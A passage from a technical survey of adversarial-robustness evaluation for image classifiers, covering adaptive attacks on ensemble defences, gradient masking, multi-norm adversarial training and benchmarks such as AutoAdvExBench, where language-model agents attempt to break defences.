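2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest result across the layers, and choose the class where this is largest. For an ensemble of equally good networks, the rule uses the median instead.

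The following example uses the median of three layers. The image shows a cat, and an attack has fooled layer C.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer C | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 0.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average gives "dog" because layer C is so confident. Under CrossMax, the two subtractions turn the cat scores into 0, 0 and −12 and the dog scores into −2, −1 and 0, so "cat" has the higher median.

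The same rule makes the gradient less useful. The dog result of −1 comes from layer B, so slightly raising layer A's dog score would not change any result, and the gradient with respect to that score is zero. Yet raising the score from 3 to above 5 would change the answer to "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three of these networks combined, without adversarial training, which was close to the best adversarially trained models of the time. They used AutoAttack's version for randomised defences on 128 images, so sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way. They also found that attacks on the defence produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class. Attacks on robust models often produce such changes, so this seemed to indicate that the gradients were useful.

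### From 61.8% to 11.3%

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence using its public code. Their version had 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.8% under AutoAttack.

They first checked whether the original attack was strong enough, using Zimmermann and colleagues' unit test. The tester replaces the network's final layer with one trained so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack on this altered classifier. Any image on which the attack fails therefore counts against it. The original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

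A low pass rate shows that an attack is too weak, but not how much it overestimates the model's accuracy under attack. AutoAttack had lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. If it had found 60% of the vulnerable images, the true drop would be about 45 points, leaving an accuracy of 44%. Better attacks lowered accuracy far below 44%.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image and found it full of sharp spikes. When they fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother, though it still had a dip that could trap a gradient attack. They then built a stronger attack in stages. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, except for AutoAttack, which is a separate attack.

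| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because a long run meets many different random draws and their errors partly cancel.

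The next stage produced the largest drop on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, and the attack became much more effective against this modified version. This could have meant either that CrossMax masked gradients or that it made the defence truly robust. They then tried the same images on the original defence, where they also worked, so CrossMax had made the adversarial examples harder to find without eliminating them.

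In the last stage, they used up to 400 steps and 100 random draws per step, or up to 40,000 gradient computations for one image. Using more than 100 draws brought no consistent improvement. They also replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

A second attack, based on AutoAttack's APGD, reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%. It starts with a perturbation budget of 3ε, then reduces it to 2ε and finally to ε, which helps it find a promising direction before the real limit applies. The defence classified only 10.9% of images correctly under both attacks.

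These scores come from 100 test images and ten runs of each attack. With a sample of that size, a score of 11.3% is compatible with about 6% to 19% on the full test set, but not with 61.8%.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

The first version of this critique, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack did not enforce the 8/255 limit on the total change to an image. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image the previous round had produced. Each round applied the limit only to the change from its own starting image, so the changes could add up.

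Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that he found the mistake by examining the critics' code, after failing to reproduce the result with his own code, which tracked the total change. In the critics' code, the total change in the image was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255, or 0.63 on the 0–1 scale. That is more than enough to turn any image plain grey, so low accuracy at that size is not evidence of a weakness at 8/255.

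The critics acknowledged the error within days, in December 2024. The figures in the table come from their corrected version, which also includes work by a second group that had been testing the defence separately. For the corrected PGD attack, one script saves the adversarial images and another measures and classifies them. This separate check is the last step of the procedure and would have caught the original mistake.

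The two sides now disagree more about what the results mean than about the numbers. Fort maintains that the defence is meaningfully robust. The critics attacked a simple demonstration version, whereas he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers available for prediction. He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence, because they also change what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had.

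Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence's robustness was overclaimed. They had hoped it might be a new route to robustness, alongside adversarial training, mathematical certification and randomized smoothing, but decided it was not. They also don't accept image changes that resemble the target class as evidence of robustness. Only some of their own successful changes had this resemblance, and an earlier defence, ME-Net, had combined recognisable changes with low robustness. They do think the multi-resolution idea is useful for other purposes, such as generating images.

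The critics have the stronger case on the original claims, although they could not test the largest models because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Fort's 20% is an upper bound, like any other attack score, and is less than half the 44.8% of the leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench. Two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence about human perception. If changes of 8/255 often alter what people see, that budget is too large for testing any defence, so adversarially trained models might deserve higher scores too.

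### When the members' gradients mislead

Ensembles with no random components can also get inflated robustness scores under standard attacks. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) give two reasons in *MORA*. First, the rule that combines the members can leave an attack with little or no gradient to follow, because a vote has no usable gradient and averaged probabilities have almost none when the members are very confident. Second, members trained to differ have gradients that partly cancel, so an attack on the average may make slow progress against every member, even though fooling a few of them would be enough.

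Their attack, also called MORA, weights each member by how much the ensemble's lead would shrink if that member's lead shrank. A member the attack has already fooled gets a weight of zero. Suppose an ensemble averages probabilities, and three members give the correct class 0.6, 0.9 and 0.999 and the rest to one rival class. The weights are then in the ratio 0.48 to 0.18 to 0.002, so the attack concentrates on the member closest to changing its answer. If the ensemble averages logits instead, every member that is still correct gets the same weight. If the members vote, MORA replaces the vote with a smooth approximation. It also rescales the logits to keep the gradient from vanishing.

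Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual budget. The table shows robust accuracy for five-network ensembles, with each defence combined in three ways.

| Defence | Probabilities: AutoAttack | Probabilities: MORA | Vote: AutoAttack | Vote: MORA | Logits: AutoAttack | Logits: MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 2.2% | 0.7% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
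| DVERGE | 43.3% | 39.5% | 39.2% | 34.5% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| GAL | 23.9% | 16.1% | 20.8% | 12.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| TRS | 13.2% | 12.5% | 10.3% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

When the four defences average logits, AutoAttack's results are all within a percentage point of MORA's. The gaps are mostly larger when the defences average probabilities or vote, so the combining rule accounts for much of AutoAttack's error. Plain PGD was a weaker attack, leaving the GAL ensemble with 37.6% accuracy when it averaged probabilities. MORA also used fewer steps than AutoAttack, at most 1,400 compared with 4,900.

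Averaging logits was the most robust of the three rules for these ensembles, although all four defences originally averaged probabilities. Voting was the least robust, which is surprising because an attacker has to fool at least half the members to change the outcome, whereas fooling two of eight could be enough when logits were averaged. None of the rules provides much protection at larger budgets. By ε = 0.02, or about 5/255, most of the CIFAR-10 ensembles had accuracy at or near zero.

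For DVERGE ensembles that average the probabilities of adversarially trained members, however, AutoAttack and MORA gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other at ε = 0.03. Adding members made these ensembles less robust, as accuracy under attack fell from 42.7% with three members to 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. Clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7%, so the larger ensembles may simply have traded robustness for clean accuracy.

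### Ensembles that pick a member at random

A randomised ensemble runs one randomly chosen member for each prediction, so it takes no more computation than a single network, and an attacker can't know which member will run. Its robust accuracy is averaged over the random choice, so a change that fools one of two equally likely members halves the accuracy on that image.

The obvious adaptive attack runs PGD on the members' average loss. This average is exact when the members are known, so the attack appears to follow the procedure correctly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that it can still miss adversarial examples, because a high average loss does not necessarily mean an error.

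Suppose the correct class has a lead of 1 − a in one member and 1 − b in the other, where a and b are the changes to two pixels, and the L2 budget is 1.2. The average loss is highest when the attacker splits the budget evenly and changes each pixel by 0.85. Both leads are then 0.15, so both members are still right. If the attacker puts the whole budget into the first pixel, the first member's lead falls to −0.2 and the ensemble is wrong half the time, although the average loss is lower. The procedure fails here at its second step, matching the loss to the decision.

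Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members one by one. It estimates the smallest change that would fool the current member, adds enough of that change to the perturbation so far, and scales the total to fit the budget. It keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's average accuracy has not risen. When the members are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the image correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists.

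They tested ARC on pairs of networks trained by boosted adversarial training, which gives the first network ordinary adversarial training and trains the second on adversarial examples made against the first. For 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the first network alone had 45.7% accuracy under PGD. The randomised pair had 61.1% under PGD on the average loss, an apparent gain of 15 percentage points, but only 40.7% under ARC. The pair was therefore less robust than its first member alone. The same happened with the four other network designs they tested.

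Running PGD on the average loss from ten random starts gave 63.0%, slightly worse for the attacker than a single run. This can happen because extra starts help to find a higher average loss but, as the two-pixel example shows, the change with the highest average loss may not fool any model in the ensemble. Stable accuracy after many restarts is reassuring only if the attack maximises the right quantity.

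ARC had an even larger effect on a randomised ensemble of three DVERGE networks, cutting accuracy from 43.4% to 14.9%. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others, but this resistance to transfer did not make the ensemble robust.

### Randomness combined with masked gradients

AutoAttack includes the query-based Square Attack partly as a safeguard against masked gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) show in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* how a simple ensemble can defeat both Square Attack and AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

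They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and adversarially trained only this front end, for at most one epoch and with a tiny learning rate. Every operation in the combined model has a usable derivative, and the front end has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients pass through. Yet 50 steps of PGD from five starts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. A BPDA-style attack, which used an approximate gradient, succeeded almost every time.

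Square Attack could partly overcome the masking in a single model. Boytsov and colleagues then built an ensemble of three such models and picked one at random for every query. Square Attack relies on measuring which changes lower the correct class's score, but in this ensemble the score also changes whenever the defence switches models.

When AutoAttack detects a random defence, it prints an easily missed warning that suggests using its randomised version. That version contains only gradient attacks, which gradient masking defeats. In the most extreme CIFAR-10 case, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends, the ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The AutoAttack figure is far above the 75.3% of the leading network on RobustBench, a leaderboard that does not accept randomised models. With ordinary classifiers, the ensembles still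 scored close to the best published defences under AutoAttack, but had almost no accuracy under adaptive attack. Boytsov et al. (2025), the published version of the study, gives the budget for the CIFAR-10 comparison as 8/255. The researchers built these ensembles to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack, not as a new defence.

### Stacks of weak defences

Stacked defences rely on each component to cover the others' weaknesses. He, Wei and colleagues tested this idea with adaptive attacks in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017).

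Feature squeezing, one of the defences attacked, makes two simplified versions of an image. The first uses fewer colour levels, which should remove small changes to many pixels. The second replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which should remove large changes to a few pixels. The defence classifies the original and both simplified versions, and rejects the image if the predicted probabilities differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attacks that did not account for the defence, including FGSM.

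He and colleagues first attacked each simplification separately, with a Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, they needed an average L2 change of 0.214 without a defence, 0.945 with the reduced colours and 0.205 with the median filter. Reducing the colours made the attack harder, though He and colleagues still considered the changes imperceptible. The filter didn't help. They then made images that the classifier labelled the same way with and without squeezing, so there was no difference to detect.

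He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different groups had designed independently. Fooling all three took only slightly more distortion than fooling the strongest one. Adversarial examples made with knowledge of one defence often fooled others too, which suggests that one change to an image can get past several detectors. The combination would have been much harder to fool if each detector had required a separate change. The study used up to 100 test images per dataset, and the defences are old, so it does not rule out a better combination.

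### Testing by language-model agents

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought that designing adaptive attacks could not be automated, but language-model agents have since begun to do some of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents could break image defences without human help. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in real research code. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in the paper, broke 79% and 30%.

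In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark, which has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. This is a looser standard than finding its true robustness, since a defence whose accuracy fell from 90% to 44% would count as broken even if a better attack could reduce it to zero.

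The agents worked in four stages, which resemble the start of the procedure above. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at that point, the numbers of research defences that passed each stage were:

- 31 of 51 for running the defence as a single function;
- 22 for making that function differentiable;
- 13 for a working FGSM attack;
- 11 for a working PGD attack.

Most failures came before the agent had a useful gradient. In one case, for a step with no derivative, the agent invented a gradient that added up the pixels, which ran without errors but was useless for an attack. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right repair. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

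The 37% and 87% figures date from July 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents developed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

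## Testing a defence on kinds of attack it was not trained for

A defence can withstand every attack within one budget and still fail against a different kind of change, such as a slight rotation, or a few large pixel changes instead of many small ones. Whether FGSM is a new kind of attack for a defence depends on which changes the designers used in training.

### When FGSM is a new kind of attack

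FGSM at 8/255 adds little to the evaluation of a defence trained on PGD examples at the same L∞ budget, because it searches the same set of images less thoroughly. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 0.03. The classifier labelled 57.4% of test images correctly under FGSM and 50.7% under a set of L∞ attacks that included PGD. The FGSM score would matter only if it were lower than the other, which would suggest gradient masking.

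FGSM is a new kind of attack for a defence built against L2 changes. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, but an unclipped FGSM change at 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, about three and a half times that. The largest FGSM step that fits within the L2 budget is about 2.3/255, and the largest that fits within an L1 budget of 12 is about 1/255. Conversely, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times the limit under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

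FGSM is also an unseen attack for a defence trained against rotations or against patches, which can change the pixels in a small area of the image by any amount. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. It correctly classified about 83% of images under those changes, but none under L∞ attacks at 4/255.

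FGSM is a weak search for adversarial examples. Maini and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on L2 changes and attacked it with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 68.3% under FGSM but 0.4% under all their L∞ attacks together, so FGSM alone would have overstated how much robustness carried over to the new norm. A defence that passes FGSM therefore still needs a PGD test at the same budget.

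### Setting up the test

A test of generalisation can follow these steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each defence, labelled with the attacks it trained on, and a column for each test attack.
2. Fix the budget for every kind of change before running any attack.
3. Hold out at least one kind of change. Don't use it for training, for tuning or for choosing which saved weights to keep.
4. Run several searches for each kind of change, including one that does not use gradients.
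5. Attack the same images every time and record which ones survive.
6. Report the accuracy under each kind of change, the average, and the union accuracy.

A defence may resist a small change and fail against a larger one of the same kind, so the choice of budgets matters. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found that a classifier trained on L2 changes seemed to resist elastic warping, which bends the image slightly, until they increased the warping. They therefore use a range of budgets for each attack. The range starts where a classifier trained on that attack is still almost as accurate as an ordinary classifier is on clean images. It ends where that classifier's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people.

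*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels of knowledge that a defence's designers may have about the test attacks. Designers with full knowledge can train on every kind of attack in the test. Those with partial knowledge know only some of the kinds, and those with no knowledge know none. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classifiers, because designers can train on today's attacks but not on future ones.

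The fourth step matters because training on one norm can mask gradients in another. An MNIST classifier that Maini and colleagues trained on L∞ changes had 61.8% accuracy under a gradient-based L1 attack, but only 5.3% under an L1 attack that uses no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking in a similar classifier to its first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attack cannot raise them above the threshold, whereas an L1 or L2 attack can raise a few of them far enough. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so it does not guide an attack towards those changes.

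The average in the last step gives little information about how many images stay correct under every attack. Suppose three attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correct, for an average of 60%. If all three break the same 40 images, the union accuracy is also 60%. If instead the first breaks images 1 to 40, the second 41 to 80, and the third 81 to 100 and 1 to 20, the union accuracy is 0%. If the attacks succeeded independently, about 22 images would stay correct under all three. The union accuracy can't be higher than the lowest single accuracy, or lower than 100% minus the sum of the shares that the attacks break. For example, three attacks that each left 90 images correct would leave at least 70 correct under all three.

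The table shows six CIFAR-10 classifiers that Maini and colleagues tested on 1,000 images. AVG, MAX and MSD are ways of training on all three norms. The average leaves out the FGSM column because the L∞ column already includes FGSM.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | L∞ 0.03 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 15.6% |
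| L2 only | 90.2% | 43.4% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 51.9% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 53.7% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 47.0% |

The classifier trained only on L∞ changes had the highest accuracy under FGSM but ranked fifth of six on union accuracy. The classifier trained only on L1 changes was not robust even to L1 changes. Its accuracy was 69.1% under the L1 version of PGD, the attack it was trained on, but 7.9% under all the L1 attacks together.

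### Why robustness to one norm can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once. Their artificial images belong to class +1 or class −1 and have one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the class and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1.

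Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1. A classifier that adds them up gets a total that averages 200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right about 98% of the time. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can move the total by only 2, but an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 can move it by 400, which is enough to turn 200 into −200. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is hardly affected by a change of 0.04, but an L1 budget of 2 is enough to turn that feature from +1 to −1.

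Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. One attacker can use the L1 budget to flip the strong feature in images of class +1, and another can use the L∞ budget to raise every weak feature by 0.04 in images of class −1. Both sets of altered images then follow the same distribution, with a strong feature that is usually −1 and weak features that average 0.02. Any label the classifier gives such an image is therefore wrong for one of the two classes. The same argument works with the classes swapped, so the average error rate under the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always predicting the same class.

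Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ changes and rotations. The result holds because a rotation can move the strong feature and hide it among the weak ones.

They acknowledge that real images need not be like this. The usual budgets are meant to be small enough that people still see the right class after either kind of change. If they are, a classifier can in principle resist both. The practical question is how much accuracy a model loses when current methods train it to do so.

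Tramèr and Boneh tested this on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. A classifier trained against L∞ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under them, and one trained against L1 attacks had 66.2% under those. A single classifier that matched both would have a union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks, of at most 66.2%. The best classifier they trained against both reached 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the L∞ classifier and 53.1% for the L1 classifier. For L∞ attacks and rotations, the best joint classifier reached 65.7%, and the upper limit was 71.0%.

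The conflict therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points in each case, far less than in the artificial data. The joint classifiers also reached 100% accuracy in training, which suggests that they could fit both kinds of change but did not generalise well enough to new images.

### Training on several norms at once

The simplest methods run a separate attack for each norm. AVG trains on all the resulting examples, and MAX trains only on the one with the highest loss. Maini and colleagues proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which combines the norms within a single attack:

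1. From the current image, take one gradient step for each norm. The L∞ step is an FGSM step, the L2 step follows the gradient itself, and the L1 step changes only a few pixels with steep gradients.
2. Bring each of the three results back within its own budget.
3. Keep the one with the highest loss and repeat from there.

In their tests, MSD had 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, well ahead of AVG and MAX. A later comparison in *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) did not reproduce this lead. *RAMP* lists the average and spread over five runs for an 18-layer ResNet under AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

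| Method | Examples used in training | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | All three norms | 84.6% | 40.1% ± 0.8 |
| SAT | One of the three norms, at random | 83.9% | 40.4% ± 0.7 |
| E-AT | L1 or L∞, at random | 82.2% | 42.4% ± 0.6 |
| MSD | The worst norm at each step | 81.1% | 43.9% ± 0.8 |
| MAX | The worst of three finished attacks | 80.4% | 44.0% ± 0.7 |
| RAMP | The worse of L1 and L∞, with a penalty | 81.2% | 44.6% ± 0.6 |

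RAMP is Jiang and Singh's own method. It penalises the classifier for changing its prediction under the L1 attack on images it gets right under the L∞ attack. It also mixes in part of the weight update from ordinary training on clean images. RAMP beats MAX by only 0.6 points, about as large as the spread between runs.

These results are the best evidence against the theoretical argument. In the same study, a network of this design trained only on L∞ changes had 47.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks alone. RAMP's union accuracy is less than three points below that, so also covering L1 and L2 lowered accuracy only slightly at these budgets. Most of the remaining errors come from the L∞ attack.

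The ranking of methods depends on the budgets, which is another reason to fix them in advance. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5% and RAMP's was 37.1%. E-AT never trains on L2 changes, which were the hardest to resist at a budget of 1.5.

RAMP reached 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet with larger networks already trained on L∞ changes. *S2O* (2026) extends the same training method with a term based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the highest union accuracy so far at two sets of budgets.

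Most published defences still train on one norm, and testing them only on that norm can miss weaknesses to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench. On average, their robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower across several norms than under L∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained on L∞ changes.

Training on several norms does not guarantee a balanced result either. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks 30 defences by their accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets. One defence trained on L1, L2 and L∞ changes together ranked near the top under L1 and under L0, which counts the changed pixels, but only 15th under L∞.

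### Attacks that nobody trained on

Union accuracy covers an attacker who picks one kind of change for each image, but an attacker can also combine several kinds in the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested combinations that split the budget, for example a rotation of up to 15 degrees with half the usual L∞ change. For a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two norms gives the attacker no advantage. If the full L∞ budget lowers the correct class's lead by A and the full L1 budget lowers it by B, an even split lowers it by the average of A and B, which is never more than the larger of the two.

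Their CIFAR-10 classifier behaved similarly, with 61.1% accuracy under the union of L∞ and L1 attacks and 58.0% under mixtures of them. Mixing L∞ changes with rotations reduced accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although these classifiers had been trained on both kinds of change.

Kang and colleagues tested changes further from the training attacks. They trained 48 models and attacked them with L∞, L2 and six other kinds of change. These were L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG-compressed version of the image, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, all optimised to fool the classifier. The score for each attack is

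100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies of models trained on that attack).

The table gives results for 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet-100. A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as models trained specifically for the attack. The unforeseen-attack score is the average over the six other kinds of change.

| L∞ training budget (0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Unforeseen-attack score |
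|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some L∞ training helps against every kind of attack. But raising the training budget from 4 to 16 raises the L∞ score by 17 points and lowers the score against unforeseen attacks by almost 5. A designer who tested only L∞ attacks would choose the larger budget and get a model that generalises worse.

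Training on L2 changes worked better, with an unforeseen-attack score of up to 50.7. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and reached 50.9. All the attacks in this study were targeted, so untargeted attacks would probably give lower accuracies.

An average over six attacks can also hide a complete failure under one of them. Dai and colleagues therefore report both the average and the worst case for 16 CIFAR-10 defences under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. They too score a defence by dividing its accuracy under each attack by that of a model trained on that attack. The highest average score was 67.8 out of 100, but the highest worst-case score was 3.3. Every defence had at least one attack under which its accuracy was 3.3% or less, whereas guessing would get 10%. A single very strong attack among the 180 can determine the worst-case score, so that score is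 better evidence that none of these defences is general than of how well they typically perform.

The defence with the best average was trained on L1, L2 and L∞ changes and used extra data. The second best, at 65.4, was trained only on L2 changes, with a million synthetic images. More data may help on average about as much as training on more norms. When Dai and colleagues tested extra data separately, it did not help in the worst case. Attacks that move pixels around, such as elastic warping, were generally the hardest to resist.

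Jiang and Singh also tested unseen attacks on CIFAR-10, using six kinds similar to those of Kang and colleagues. Networks trained on L1, L2 or L∞ changes alone had an average accuracy of 46% to 48% and a union accuracy of 13% to 19%. RAMP, which trains on several norms, had 50.9% and 26.1%. The gain in average accuracy was small, much as Kang and colleagues found, but the gain in union accuracy was larger. RAMP still misclassified almost three quarters of the images under at least one of the six attacks.

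### One specialist for each kind of attack

Since a classifier trained on one kind of change usually resists it best, an ensemble could use a different specialist for each kind. Averaging their predictions is risky, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two specialists may resist neither attack. Suppose an L∞ attack on a picture of a cat leaves the L∞ specialist with probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The L1 specialist, which has no protection against this change, gives 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The averages are 0.35 for "cat" and 0.65 for "dog", so the ensemble is wrong. An L1 attack reverses the specialists' roles, and the ensemble may fail again.

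The alternative is a selector that decides which specialist to use. Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple one for L∞ changes and rotations. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at the edges, so the selector sends any image with such pixels to the rotation specialist and the rest to the L∞ specialist. It would then match the specialists' average accuracy under the two attacks, about 77%, compared with 73.0% for the best jointly trained classifier. The union accuracy could be from 54% to 71%, depending on how much the specialists' errors overlap.

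An attacker who mixes the two kinds of change could do much more damage. Shifting the image by one pixel would leave a black edge and send the image to the rotation specialist. The attacker could then add an L∞ change, which that specialist was not trained to resist.

*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) combines adversarially trained experts for several kinds of change, and reports better results than earlier joint training methods, including MSD. *Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021) trains one expert for each kind of change and transfers their robustness to a single generalist network, so there is no selector to attack. Jiang and Singh consider joint training a stronger approach than ensembles, because ensembles depend on correctly recognising the type of adversarial example.

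Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, tested what happens when the attacker targets the selector. Their defence is a mixture of experts, a network in which small components called routers choose the expert for each image. They build it in four steps:

1. Train one classifier on L1 changes and another on L∞ changes.
2. Connect the two sets of weights by a curve, and train the curve so that the classifiers along it resist all three norms.
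3. Choose four classifiers from the curve, one that is best on clean images and one that is best under each norm.
4. Copy three important layers from each of the four into one network as experts, share the other layers, and train a router at each of the three layers to pick an expert.

Under AutoAttack, union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9% for a method that uses a single classifier from such a curve and 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 39.7%, 37.5% and 35.8%.

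Zhang and Wang then designed an L∞ attack that pushes the routers towards the L1 expert and makes that expert misclassify the image. They varied how specialised the experts could be by changing a tolerance. At a tolerance of 2, an expert's accuracy under its worst norm can be at most two percentage points below that of the best classifier on the curve.

| Images | Tolerance | L∞ accuracy, AutoAttack | L∞ accuracy, attack on router and expert |
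|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.3% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.5% | 15.7% |

With more specialised experts, accuracy rises under AutoAttack and falls under the attack on the router. A likely reason is that the router's choice of expert is all or nothing. A small change to the image usually doesn't alter that choice, so AutoAttack's gradient gives little indication that another expert would be easier to fool.

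Zhang and Wang therefore use a tolerance of 2, but the new attack also casts doubt on their main comparison. If the attack kept to the same L∞ budget as AutoAttack, the defence's union accuracy is at most 14.6% on CIFAR-100, below both single networks, and at most 38.2% on ImageNet-100, less than one point above the better single network. The single networks' scores are also upper bounds, but those networks have no router to attack. The new attack targets only one of the four experts under one norm, so an attacker who tried all four could lower the defence's accuracy further.

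## Judging one published ensemble evaluation

Naseem and colleagues tested their ensemble defence, E-SMAD, against FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The results differ so much that a reader has to decide which to believe. The published tables have enough detail to make most of that judgement without running any code.

### How E-SMAD works

The defence uses distillation, which trains a student network on the outputs of a teacher network. Distillation divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Logits of 12, 9 and 6 become probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00 at the normal temperature of 1, and 0.38, 0.33 and 0.28 at a temperature of 20.

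E-SMAD has three students with the same design as the teacher. The procedure is:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels at a temperature of 20.
2. Choose ten temperatures, such as 20 to 29, one for each class. The correct class always gets the lowest. Shuffle the other nine differently for each student.
3. Divide the teacher's logits by these temperatures and apply softmax, which gives a set of soft labels.
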